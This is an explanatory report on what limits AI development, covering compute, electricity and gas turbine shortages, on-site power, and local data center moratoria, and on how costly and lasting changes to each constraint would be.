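# Which Constraints on AI Development Are Cheap to Change and Which Are Costly

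## What limits AI development, and how to measure the cost of changing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of designing, training and improving AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. It needs chips, electricity, data, skilled people and money, as well as laws and neighbors that allow it. A constraint is anything that limits the speed or direction of this work. Governments, companies and campaigners try to change these constraints, some to speed AI up and others to slow or steer it, often because they fear that AI systems will become very capable before anyone can reliably control them. The effort required can range from signing a document to a decade of construction, and the effects can last anywhere from a month to a generation.

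### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights) learns to predict text. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant by attempting tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The company then runs many copies of the finished model for its customers.

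*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations). People are needed to produce and combine them.

Compute comes from chips that run on electricity. The research group Epoch AI measures fleets of chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data center chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The fleet's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

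Data for pretraining comes largely from the internet. Later training also draws on people who demonstrate tasks or grade answers, part of a data-labeling market that Sastry and colleagues put at $5 billion in 2023. Researchers supply the algorithms, and a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. But researchers also need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual, because without researchers there is nothing worth running on the chips.

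AI developers can buy most of the other inputs they need. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI estimates the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. But money can also run short. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had reached minus $42.4 billion. *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that infrastructure costs are pushing some of Microsoft's rivals to raise more money from investors.

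The last input is permission: building permits, grid connections, export licenses, and the tolerance of people who live nearby. After a large data center project in Virginia was cancelled, Hsiao (2026) suggested in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips.

### The binding constraint

Suppose a company has chips that need 10 gigawatts at full load, cooling and networking included, and an electricity supply of 8. A fifth of the chips stand idle. Buying more chips only adds to the idle ones. By the same logic, a rule that stopped the company from buying more chips would not slow it down. Two more gigawatts would put every chip to work, and a third would do nothing, because chips would then be the limit. (For scale, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major makers as of 2025 would need about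 30 gigawatts.)

The binding constraint is the one that sets the pace at a given moment, so relaxing any other has little effect. A teaching calculator for a Stanford course applies this idea to growth rates. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, networking 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so usable compute grows 15%. If energy growth rises to 50%, usable compute still grows only 28%, because memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck. The course presents this as a toy model, and its numbers are not a forecast; Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The calculator also compares only growth rates. The slowest-growing input will eventually be the binding constraint, but today's constraint depends on how much of each input there is.

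Observers disagree about which constraint limits AI development most today. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 forecast, expected power to become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing. *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also names power as the binding constraint. But eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports worsening shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. *The AI Bullwhip* (2026), by the investor Tunguz, describes shortages moving gradually from one component to another: processors in 2023, memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, then ordinary server processors, and hard disks and data center buildings in 2026. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the binding constraint can differ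 by month, region and company.

A constraint can also affect one developer differently from the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. A shortage of transformers or memory therefore raises their rent, but they can outbid other tenants. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies that together start with 20% of world compute, and whose compute grows a third faster than the world total, hold about 80% within five years. While leading developers can still increase their share, a limit on the total number of new data centers could restrict smaller users well before it slowed frontier development.

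### Five questions to ask of any change

The first thing to know about a change is its time to effect, which is how long after the decision AI development becomes measurably different. Data center construction, for example, can take from months to years. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for that size, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years.

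The cost of changing a constraint includes money, political effort, and the benefits people forgo when a useful technology arrives later. Tunguz, for example, puts the price of data center facilities at $20 billion per gigawatt. Whoever decides on a change may bear very little of its cost.

A third question is who must act, and how many of them are veto holders, meaning people or bodies that can stop the change by refusing. If five bodies must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the change goes through about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is only a rough guide because in practice their decisions are linked, since a county board and a state regulator hear the same protests.

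The fourth is whether developers can substitute for the constrained input, either by using more of another input or by using a different version of the same one. In Tadepalli's simple formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor means research work by people or AI and compute means the chips that run experiments. Halving compute cuts progress by 27%, and the developer needs 76% more labor to make up the loss. Developers would once have had to hire more researchers to get that labor, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates, with wide uncertainty, that AI tools have already sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

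This formula and the 10-gigawatt example imply different choices about which constraints to change. In the example, no amount of one input replaces another, so only the binding constraint is worth changing. In the formula, more of any input always helps, and can partly make up for a shortage of another. Chips and electricity are close to the example, since an unpowered chip does nothing. Researchers and experiments look more like the formula, though nobody has estimated the exponents precisely.

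Last comes durability, how long the change holds before someone reverses it, finds a way round it or makes it irrelevant.

### Why tightening and loosening differ in cost

Tightening a constraint means making it limit AI development more, and loosening it means making it limit development less. The two often have quite different costs.

Constraints on physical inputs are usually harder to loosen than to tighten. Building a new gigawatt of data centers takes billions of dollars, years of work and the consent of everyone who can block it, and any one of them can tighten the constraint by refusing. The same is true of skilled labor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written in 2024, called the talent shortage perhaps the hardest of AI's shortages to fix, because training takes so many years. By contrast, a single official can keep a skilled worker out by refusing a visa.

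Publishing an algorithm or a model's weights costs almost nothing, but almost no amount of money can undo it afterwards. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Veto holders also protect the status quo. A law that needed many people's approval to pass generally needs many people's approval to repeal, so the work of passing it brings some durability. In contrast, a successor can cancel a measure that one person had the power to order alone.

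### A simple measure of leverage

These answers can go into one rough figure:

leverage = yearly effect × expected years in force ÷ cost

If a measure faces the same chance h of reversal at the end of every year, it can be expected to stay in force for 1/h years. This is the sum of its chances of being in force each year, which are 1 in the first year, 1 − h in the second, (1 − h)² in the third, and so on. A 50% yearly chance of reversal gives an expected life of 2 years, and a 5% chance gives 20.

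Slow leakage reduces a measure's value in the same way as extra risk of reversal. If developers find ways around a fifth of the remaining effect each year, the measure with the 20-year life keeps only 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, of its expected effect from one year to the next. It then delivers the equivalent of 1/0.24, or about 4 years at full strength, instead of 20, even though the risk of reversal is unchanged.

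Timing is the bigger complication. Much of the worry about AI concerns a critical period in which AI systems take over the design of their own successors and mistakes may become hard to undo. A measure that takes effect after that period is worth little, however durable it is. In an invented example, an emergency order has a yearly effect of 6 units, starts at once and has a 50% chance of reversal each year. A statute costs the same and has a yearly effect of 2 units and a 5% chance of reversal each year, but it takes three years to come into effect. Ignoring the delay and the end of the critical period, the statute's expected total effect is 40 units and the order's is 12. If the critical period ends in four years, only the effects before then count, and the order's total is about 11 units while the statute's is about 2. If it ends in fifteen years, the statute is ahead again, by about 16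 units to 12.

So the ranking of measures depends on a date that nobody knows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in 2026 that AI able to design its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Citing this finding, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli estimates that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in the chips available for experiments. If that is right, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is weaker, and limits on research compute would slow it more.

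The terms also lack a common unit, and there is no agreed way to add up dollars, political favors and delayed medicines. The chance of reversal is seldom constant, since it can jump after an election or shrink as people get used to a rule. The measure is therefore good for distinguishing a factor of twenty from a factor of two, but too imprecise to rank constraints with similar costs.

### Why some inputs are easier to govern

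Before a rule can have any yearly effect, someone has to be able to enforce it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest input to govern because it has four properties. It is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same scale:

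| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large-scale training needs thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields, and large amounts of power and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwelcome user, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Published datasets and algorithms are harder to contain because they cost almost nothing to copy. Trained models rate "high" for concentration because few organizations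 can make the best ones, but that helps only until the weights leak or the developer releases them.

The ratings date from February 2024, and quantifiability has become more complicated since. Chips are still easy to count, but it is harder to infer how capable a model will be from the number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable proxy for capability when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but newer training methods have been weakening that link. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. At typical efficiency, about 30,000 H100s, less than 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, can perform that many operations in 100 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,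 2026), an anonymous forum post, concludes that agreements built on monitoring large clusters may miss clusters that are already big enough to matter.

Measuring what a known company does with its chips looks more promising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every developer log each job in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error near 6%.

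## Electric power for data centers, and how companies get round its shortage

In the United States, connecting chips to electricity has become one of the slowest steps in adding compute. Time to power is the wait between choosing a data center site and having electricity there at full scale. Since 2023, developers have tried to shorten this wait by ordering grid equipment and gas turbines years ahead and, more recently, by building their own power plants.

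*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how long data center projects in ten countries take to go from having their main permits and a plan for power to running their first chips. A typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. It takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Reaching full load takes about another year for a 100-megawatt site. The American figure assumes a welcoming state such as Texas, and averages projects that wait for the grid with projects that bring their own power.

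### From a grid request to a running data center

A developer who wants grid power first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, and large requests wait in a queue for this study. Connecting the data center then requires ordering and installing transformers, high-voltage breakers and sometimes new transmission lines. The region also needs enough power plants to serve the data center when everyone else's demand peaks.

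All of these waits have grown. The figures below come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), whose forecast tracks about 40,000 American generators.

| What has to arrive | Recent wait | Earlier wait |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data center | 1–3 years in most of the US, up to 7 in northern Virginia | no comparable figure |
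| Large transformer | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | 1 year before the pandemic |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | about 18 months |
| New gas power plant | 4–6 years | about 2 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 5 years (in 2023) | under 2 years (2000–2007) |

Some of the waits overlap, since a developer can order transformers while the utility studies the request. But one late item delays the whole site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common experience in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

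In Texas, requests for new grid connections had reached about 474 gigawatts by August 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of it came from data centers. The governor then paused new data center connections for an audit. Many of the requested sites will never be built, because for years a developer could reserve a place in the queue for a gigawatt-scale site with a few million dollars and hope to resell it. The length of the queue is therefore a poor measure of real demand, but serious projects still have to wait behind the speculative ones.

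Generation would be short even if the queue had no speculators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US grid gains only about 15 gigawatts a year of firm capacity, which planners can count on when demand peaks. They expect data centers alone to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026, and spare capacity to run out by 2027. Solar plants and batteries are each growing by more than 20 gigawatts a year, but planners count only a small part of this as firm, because solar plants in a region all stop producing at about the same time each evening.

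Approval to connect to the grid does not guarantee that a power plant will be built, either. PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, has offered or signed connection agreements for about 57 gigawatts of new plants. Since 2020, however, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that had signed agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, late equipment or financing.

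### The gas turbine shortage

Gas turbines are the usual source of new firm power, and utilities and data center developers together want more of them than factories can make. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had 62 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 it had 116 gigawatts, including 63 gigawatts of reservations, which are deposits that hold a place on the production line (GE Vernova, 2026). *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) gives 122 gigawatts for the end of September.

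GE Vernova's factories produce about 20 gigawatts a year, so filling its current orders would take about six years at that rate. The company plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily to those levels, filling today's orders would take a little under five years. In July 2026 the company expected that by the end of the year it would have sold most of its production through 2030, and by October it was selling delivery slots for 2032.

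Gas turbine prices have risen too. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in October that orders in 2026 would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than orders in 2025. The price of any one model has probably risen by less, because customers have been buying a larger share of small turbines derived from jet engines, which cost more per kilowatt. Most of the company's gas customers, about 80%, are utilities and other traditional buyers, and the other 20% are buying for data centers.

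High prices for gas turbines are drawing in more supply. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market while GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power expand production. Demand may also be cooling. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors of a slowdown in orders and reservations. The company signed 11 gigawatts in the third quarter, down from 20 in the second, but it shipped only 5, so its backlog still grew.

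### Power plants beside the data center

Developers who cannot wait for the grid build their own power plants on site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the plant sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, wrote that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power. By September 2026 its report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers. Buyers placed about 20 gigawatts of these in the second quarter. By comparison, the entire US grid added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Parekh.

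Companies have ordered much more on-site generation than they have built. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of American data center capacity by the end of 2026. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that plan to generate their own power, but some of these plans may be little more than announcements.

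Gas engines have gained the most from the turbine shortage. They work like very large car engines and produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts each. Utilities seldom want them, so data centers face less competition for them. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is using more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, which provide at least 2.1 gigawatts of generation for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. The surplus presumably covers cooling and engines that are out of service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the usual wait for on-site equipment in the United States at one to two years, and find that using this equipment can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner than waiting for the grid. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a 1-gigawatt off-grid data center costs about $5 billion.

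Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit far less of the nitrogen oxides that make air permits slow to get. In one Texas case, the permit for a proposed 560-megawatt fuel cell plant had a $900 fee and was issued 26 days after the state received the application. But an off-grid site has to absorb sudden swings in demand by itself, and fuel cells respond too slowly to do this without banks of supercapacitors (devices that store and release electricity very quickly). Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one planned 2.45-gigawatt site would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors, while the largest precedent is 58 megawatts.

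Other developers look for turbines that already exist. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes plans to use truck-mounted turbines and jet engines that once powered Boeing 747s. There is also a resale market for places on the production line. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16% above the factory price, or 46% with all costs included, for delivery within about two years instead of five. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, reports a revival of an older technology, in which factory-built boilers make steam to drive a turbine. It appeals to developers because it avoids the queue for gas turbines.

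Solar power with batteries needs neither a gas pipeline nor an air permit for combustion. Since June 2025, the data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small site in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A gigawatt version would need a great deal of land and storage. Without a grid connection, it would also need extra equipment to make short circuits trip the breakers.

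A data center can avoid much of this construction and get power sooner by signing a flexible grid contract, in which it agrees to use less when the grid is short. Texas regulators had approved two such arrangements by May 2026, both for data centers that draw on existing power plants. When the grid operator orders it, the data center must cut its consumption or switch to backup, and the power plant must send its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. The main drawbacks are the cost of backup equipment and the computing lost during interruptions. AI companies can tolerate more interruptions than most customers. Meta aims to keep many of its own AI data centers running 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year.

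### Waiting a year or paying double

The Carnegie study includes a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center over 12 years. Multiplying its figures by ten gives rough estimates for a 1-gigawatt site.

Such a site earns nearly $2 billion a month by renting out its chips, or about $24 billion a year. At the model's price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running at full load all year costs

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.075 ≈ $660 million.

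If on-site power costs twice as much as grid power, the site pays about $660 million more a year, which is about a thirty-sixth of the revenue it would miss by waiting a year. Doubling is a cautious assumption. Repaying a $5 billion plant over 15 years at 10% interest also takes about $660 million a year, so the total would double only if fuel and maintenance cost as much as grid power.

That comparison makes on-site power look better than it is, however, because waiting postpones most of the revenue rather than eliminating it, and the owner can also buy the chips later. The Carnegie model accounts for this. When its results are scaled up, a one-year delay costs about $5.4 billion in lifetime value, compared with $4.4 billion for doubling the price of electricity for the whole life of the site. If the company needs on-site power for only three years before it gets a grid connection, the extra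 cost is about $2 billion, which the site recovers by starting a little over three months sooner. If the company couldn't sell the power plant afterwards, it would lose $5 billion, still slightly less than the cost of a year's delay.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that how soon a data center gets power matters more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs. Demand for AI matters even more. In their model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a data center by 8.5%, while a year's delay lowers it by 5.5%. If the price of renting chips fell sharply, companies would have less reason to pay extra to start early.

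Holbrook and colleagues estimate a much larger return. They write that a gigawatt of chips can bring in up to $100 billion a year at a gross margin above 90%, which would pay for a power plant in about 20 days. The $100 billion is what an AI developer might earn by selling the output of its models, whereas the Carnegie model includes only the rent on the chips. It is also an upper estimate, because chips used for research earn nothing directly. On-site power pays for itself under either set of assumptions.

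Interruptions can cost less than either choice. At the Carnegie model's prices, an idle hour costs a 1-gigawatt site about $2.7 million, so 88 idle hours a year would cost about $240 million, well under half the extra yearly cost of on-site power in this example.

### Whether power is a limit or a price

Companies went from a single on-site power experiment to 75 gigawatts of orders in a short time. Power is therefore not a fixed ceiling on AI development, though forecasts that name it as the binding constraint can make it sound like one. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year. INNIO, which makes OpenAI's engines in Texas, plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 by 2030.

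Yet companies cannot bring a gigawatt online within a month, however much they spend. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico, has had trouble with both its permits and its gas pipeline. Its developers applied in November 2025 to run two large groups of gas turbines, with emissions caps set just below the level that triggers a full federal review. The state received 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which should cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. In August the state's supreme court halted the permit process, and in September it refused to let the process resume. The pipeline was also due in August but still had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028.

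xAI, Musk's AI company, avoided some of these veto holders by putting its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit under a rule for temporary equipment, though opponents are challenging the rule in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant.

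The power shortage therefore limits what companies can build over about a year, but over two or three years it mostly raises what they pay. A company that buys someone else's place in the turbine queue gets power sooner, but the other buyer gets it later and the total supply of turbines does not change. Only new factory capacity increases that supply, and installing the extra equipment takes transformers, switchgear and electricians that other projects also need. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States will be short of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. If its forecasts of demand are right, data centers will need more than 50 gigawatts a year of on-site power equipment by 2029.

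Raising the price of electricity is therefore a weak way to slow AI development. Even a tax that doubled the price would cost a site's owner less than a one-year delay would. Refusing a permit or a pipeline does more, but the effect on the industry lasts only until the developer finds another site or kind of generator. A refusal that delays one site by two years may delay a company with several sites by only a few months. A lasting effect would require many jurisdictions to refuse at once, or restrictions on something that every alternative needs, such as transformers.

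### China's larger supply

China has far less trouble generating enough electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it produced about a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Since 2005, its yearly output has increased by more than 20 times as much as America's. Its government can also override local opposition and speed up permits.

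So far this has not given China more compute. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 14%. China's main limit is chips, of which it made only 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. It already has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly produce, so another power plant would add almost nothing to its AI development today. But if China learns to make many more advanced chips, or can buy them abroad, it could use them without the years of waiting for power that American developers face.

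## Local bans on data centers, and the earlier case of nuclear power

Local refusals can slow the industry only if many places refuse at once. In 2025 and 2026, a growing number of American towns and counties refused data centers, mostly through moratoria, which are temporary bans. During a moratorium, the local government usually stops accepting applications for data centers while it writes zoning rules for them.

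### From a few towns to a whole state

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year. Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* describes it as one of the first American cities to do so. Bans in Maryland began in Prince George's County later that year. They have since reached nine counties and Baltimore, which together hold three-quarters of the state's residents, according to *Maryland Counties Are Pressing “Pause” on Data Centers* by CCAN Action Fund, a campaign group that opposes the projects.

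National counts vary widely. S&P Global reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 local moratoriums in July 2026. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) put the number at 100 or more in the same week. In August the National League of Cities listed 76 local governments that had tried to impose a moratorium, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The highest figure is in the headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*. Even 300 would be under 1% of the roughly 39,000 American counties, municipalities and townships, although most of those will never attract a large data center.

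States have moved more slowly, because more people can stop a state law. Maine's legislature voted to block data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026 because it did not exempt one project at a former mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. It would halt state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on July 14, which made New York the first state with a moratorium on data center permits. Her office told Newsday that an order would address residents' concerns sooner (Hughes,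 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

The order is narrower than the bill. It requires the state's environmental department to hold applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the department had declared an application complete before July 14. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It covers only discretionary permits, which officials may refuse. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that the order does not block projects that need only routine state registrations, and that it does not affect local permits.

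The pause ends when another department files a final study of the environmental effects of data centers. Hochul said this would take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, but according to a summary by another law firm, Anderson Kill, the department has 12 months. In either case, a late study would prolong the pause.

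The legislature's bill is still pending. According to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), it was on its way to Hochul on December 2. Besides lowering the threshold, it would make developers get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources. It would also require public hearings on individual projects and make some large data centers fund programs for their host towns, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

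The Texas pause on new grid connections does not go as far, because it does not ban construction (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*).

Voters have been more willing than legislators to restrict data centers. By November 4, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and chosen tighter control in 46 of them, according to Ballotpedia figures quoted in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the results of the 41 votes held on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including 5 full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 measures in favor of them. The only vote against tighter control was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nine of the 41 measures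 were non-binding.

These places are not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*) and so came up where opponents had already organized. But opposition extends beyond these places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

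### Why a local ban is cheap

In most towns, the council can impose a moratorium with one majority vote. The mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed one on November 6, and the council approved it four days later with immediate effect. The city had no applications for data centers of the kind it banned, so no developer had money at stake. In Edmond, Oklahoma, the council voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its existing moratorium to June 30, 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and a 135-day pause passed 7–5.

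The people who vote for a ban live near the site and would have to put up with its noise and perhaps higher electricity bills. Most of those who would benefit from more AI computing live elsewhere and have no vote. The town gives up property tax and some jobs, and the developer can lose what it has already spent. One company says it had spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project in Chatham County, North Carolina, before the county's moratorium. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) notes that fighting bans is laborious because the industry has to lobby hundreds of separate governments.

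A ban becomes expensive if the local government lacked the power to impose it. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority, so when Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium, a developer sued it in federal court for $100 million. The commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium after two weeks. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the developer then dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. Developers are also suing Chatham County and Imperial County, California.

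Most moratoria are short even when nobody sues. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 of them up to April 2026, including some on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. Most run for 6 to 12 months. Of the 198 that governments had adopted, about a quarter had already expired, been rescinded or been replaced, although many were only a few months old. A council can renew a pause, as Edmond did, but permanent rules that let companies build usually replace it.

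Some places have committed to longer bans. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium through 2031. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

### Whether projects stop or move

Data Center Watch, which sells research on the political risks of data center projects, has compiled the most quoted figures. Its first report counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18 billion was blocked. Its report on the second quarter of 2026 put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion, according to press coverage linked in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The news site Heatmap counted in its own database at least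 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts in total.

That is a little under a quarter of the 21 gigawatts that forecasters expected American data centers to add in 2026. But the cancellations may overstate the capacity lost, because developers often pursue several sites for each data center they mean to build, and a project that fails in one county may move to another.

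Suppose local governments refuse a fifth of all planned capacity, and every refused project opens elsewhere a year later. The average delay across the industry would be 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months. If a third of the refused capacity is instead never built, the industry loses about 7% of its planned capacity. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. More than two-thirds of the refused capacity may move, because companies now have strong reasons to keep looking for sites.

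Construction has not slowed so far. Mid-2026 figures from the property firm CBRE, as reported by the trade blog TradesmenUp, show record construction and record-low vacancy. But this is weak evidence about the bans, because most buildings under construction then had received their permits before the bans spread. If the bans have a large effect, it will appear in 2027 and 2028.

Three earlier pauses abroad have had more time to show effects. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity, open only to very efficient designs, and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. Meanwhile, developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts there in 2021 and well over a gigawatt in 2024, including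 sites planned and under construction. Cheap land and power also drew companies to Johor, but much of this capacity serves customers who would otherwise have sought it in Singapore.

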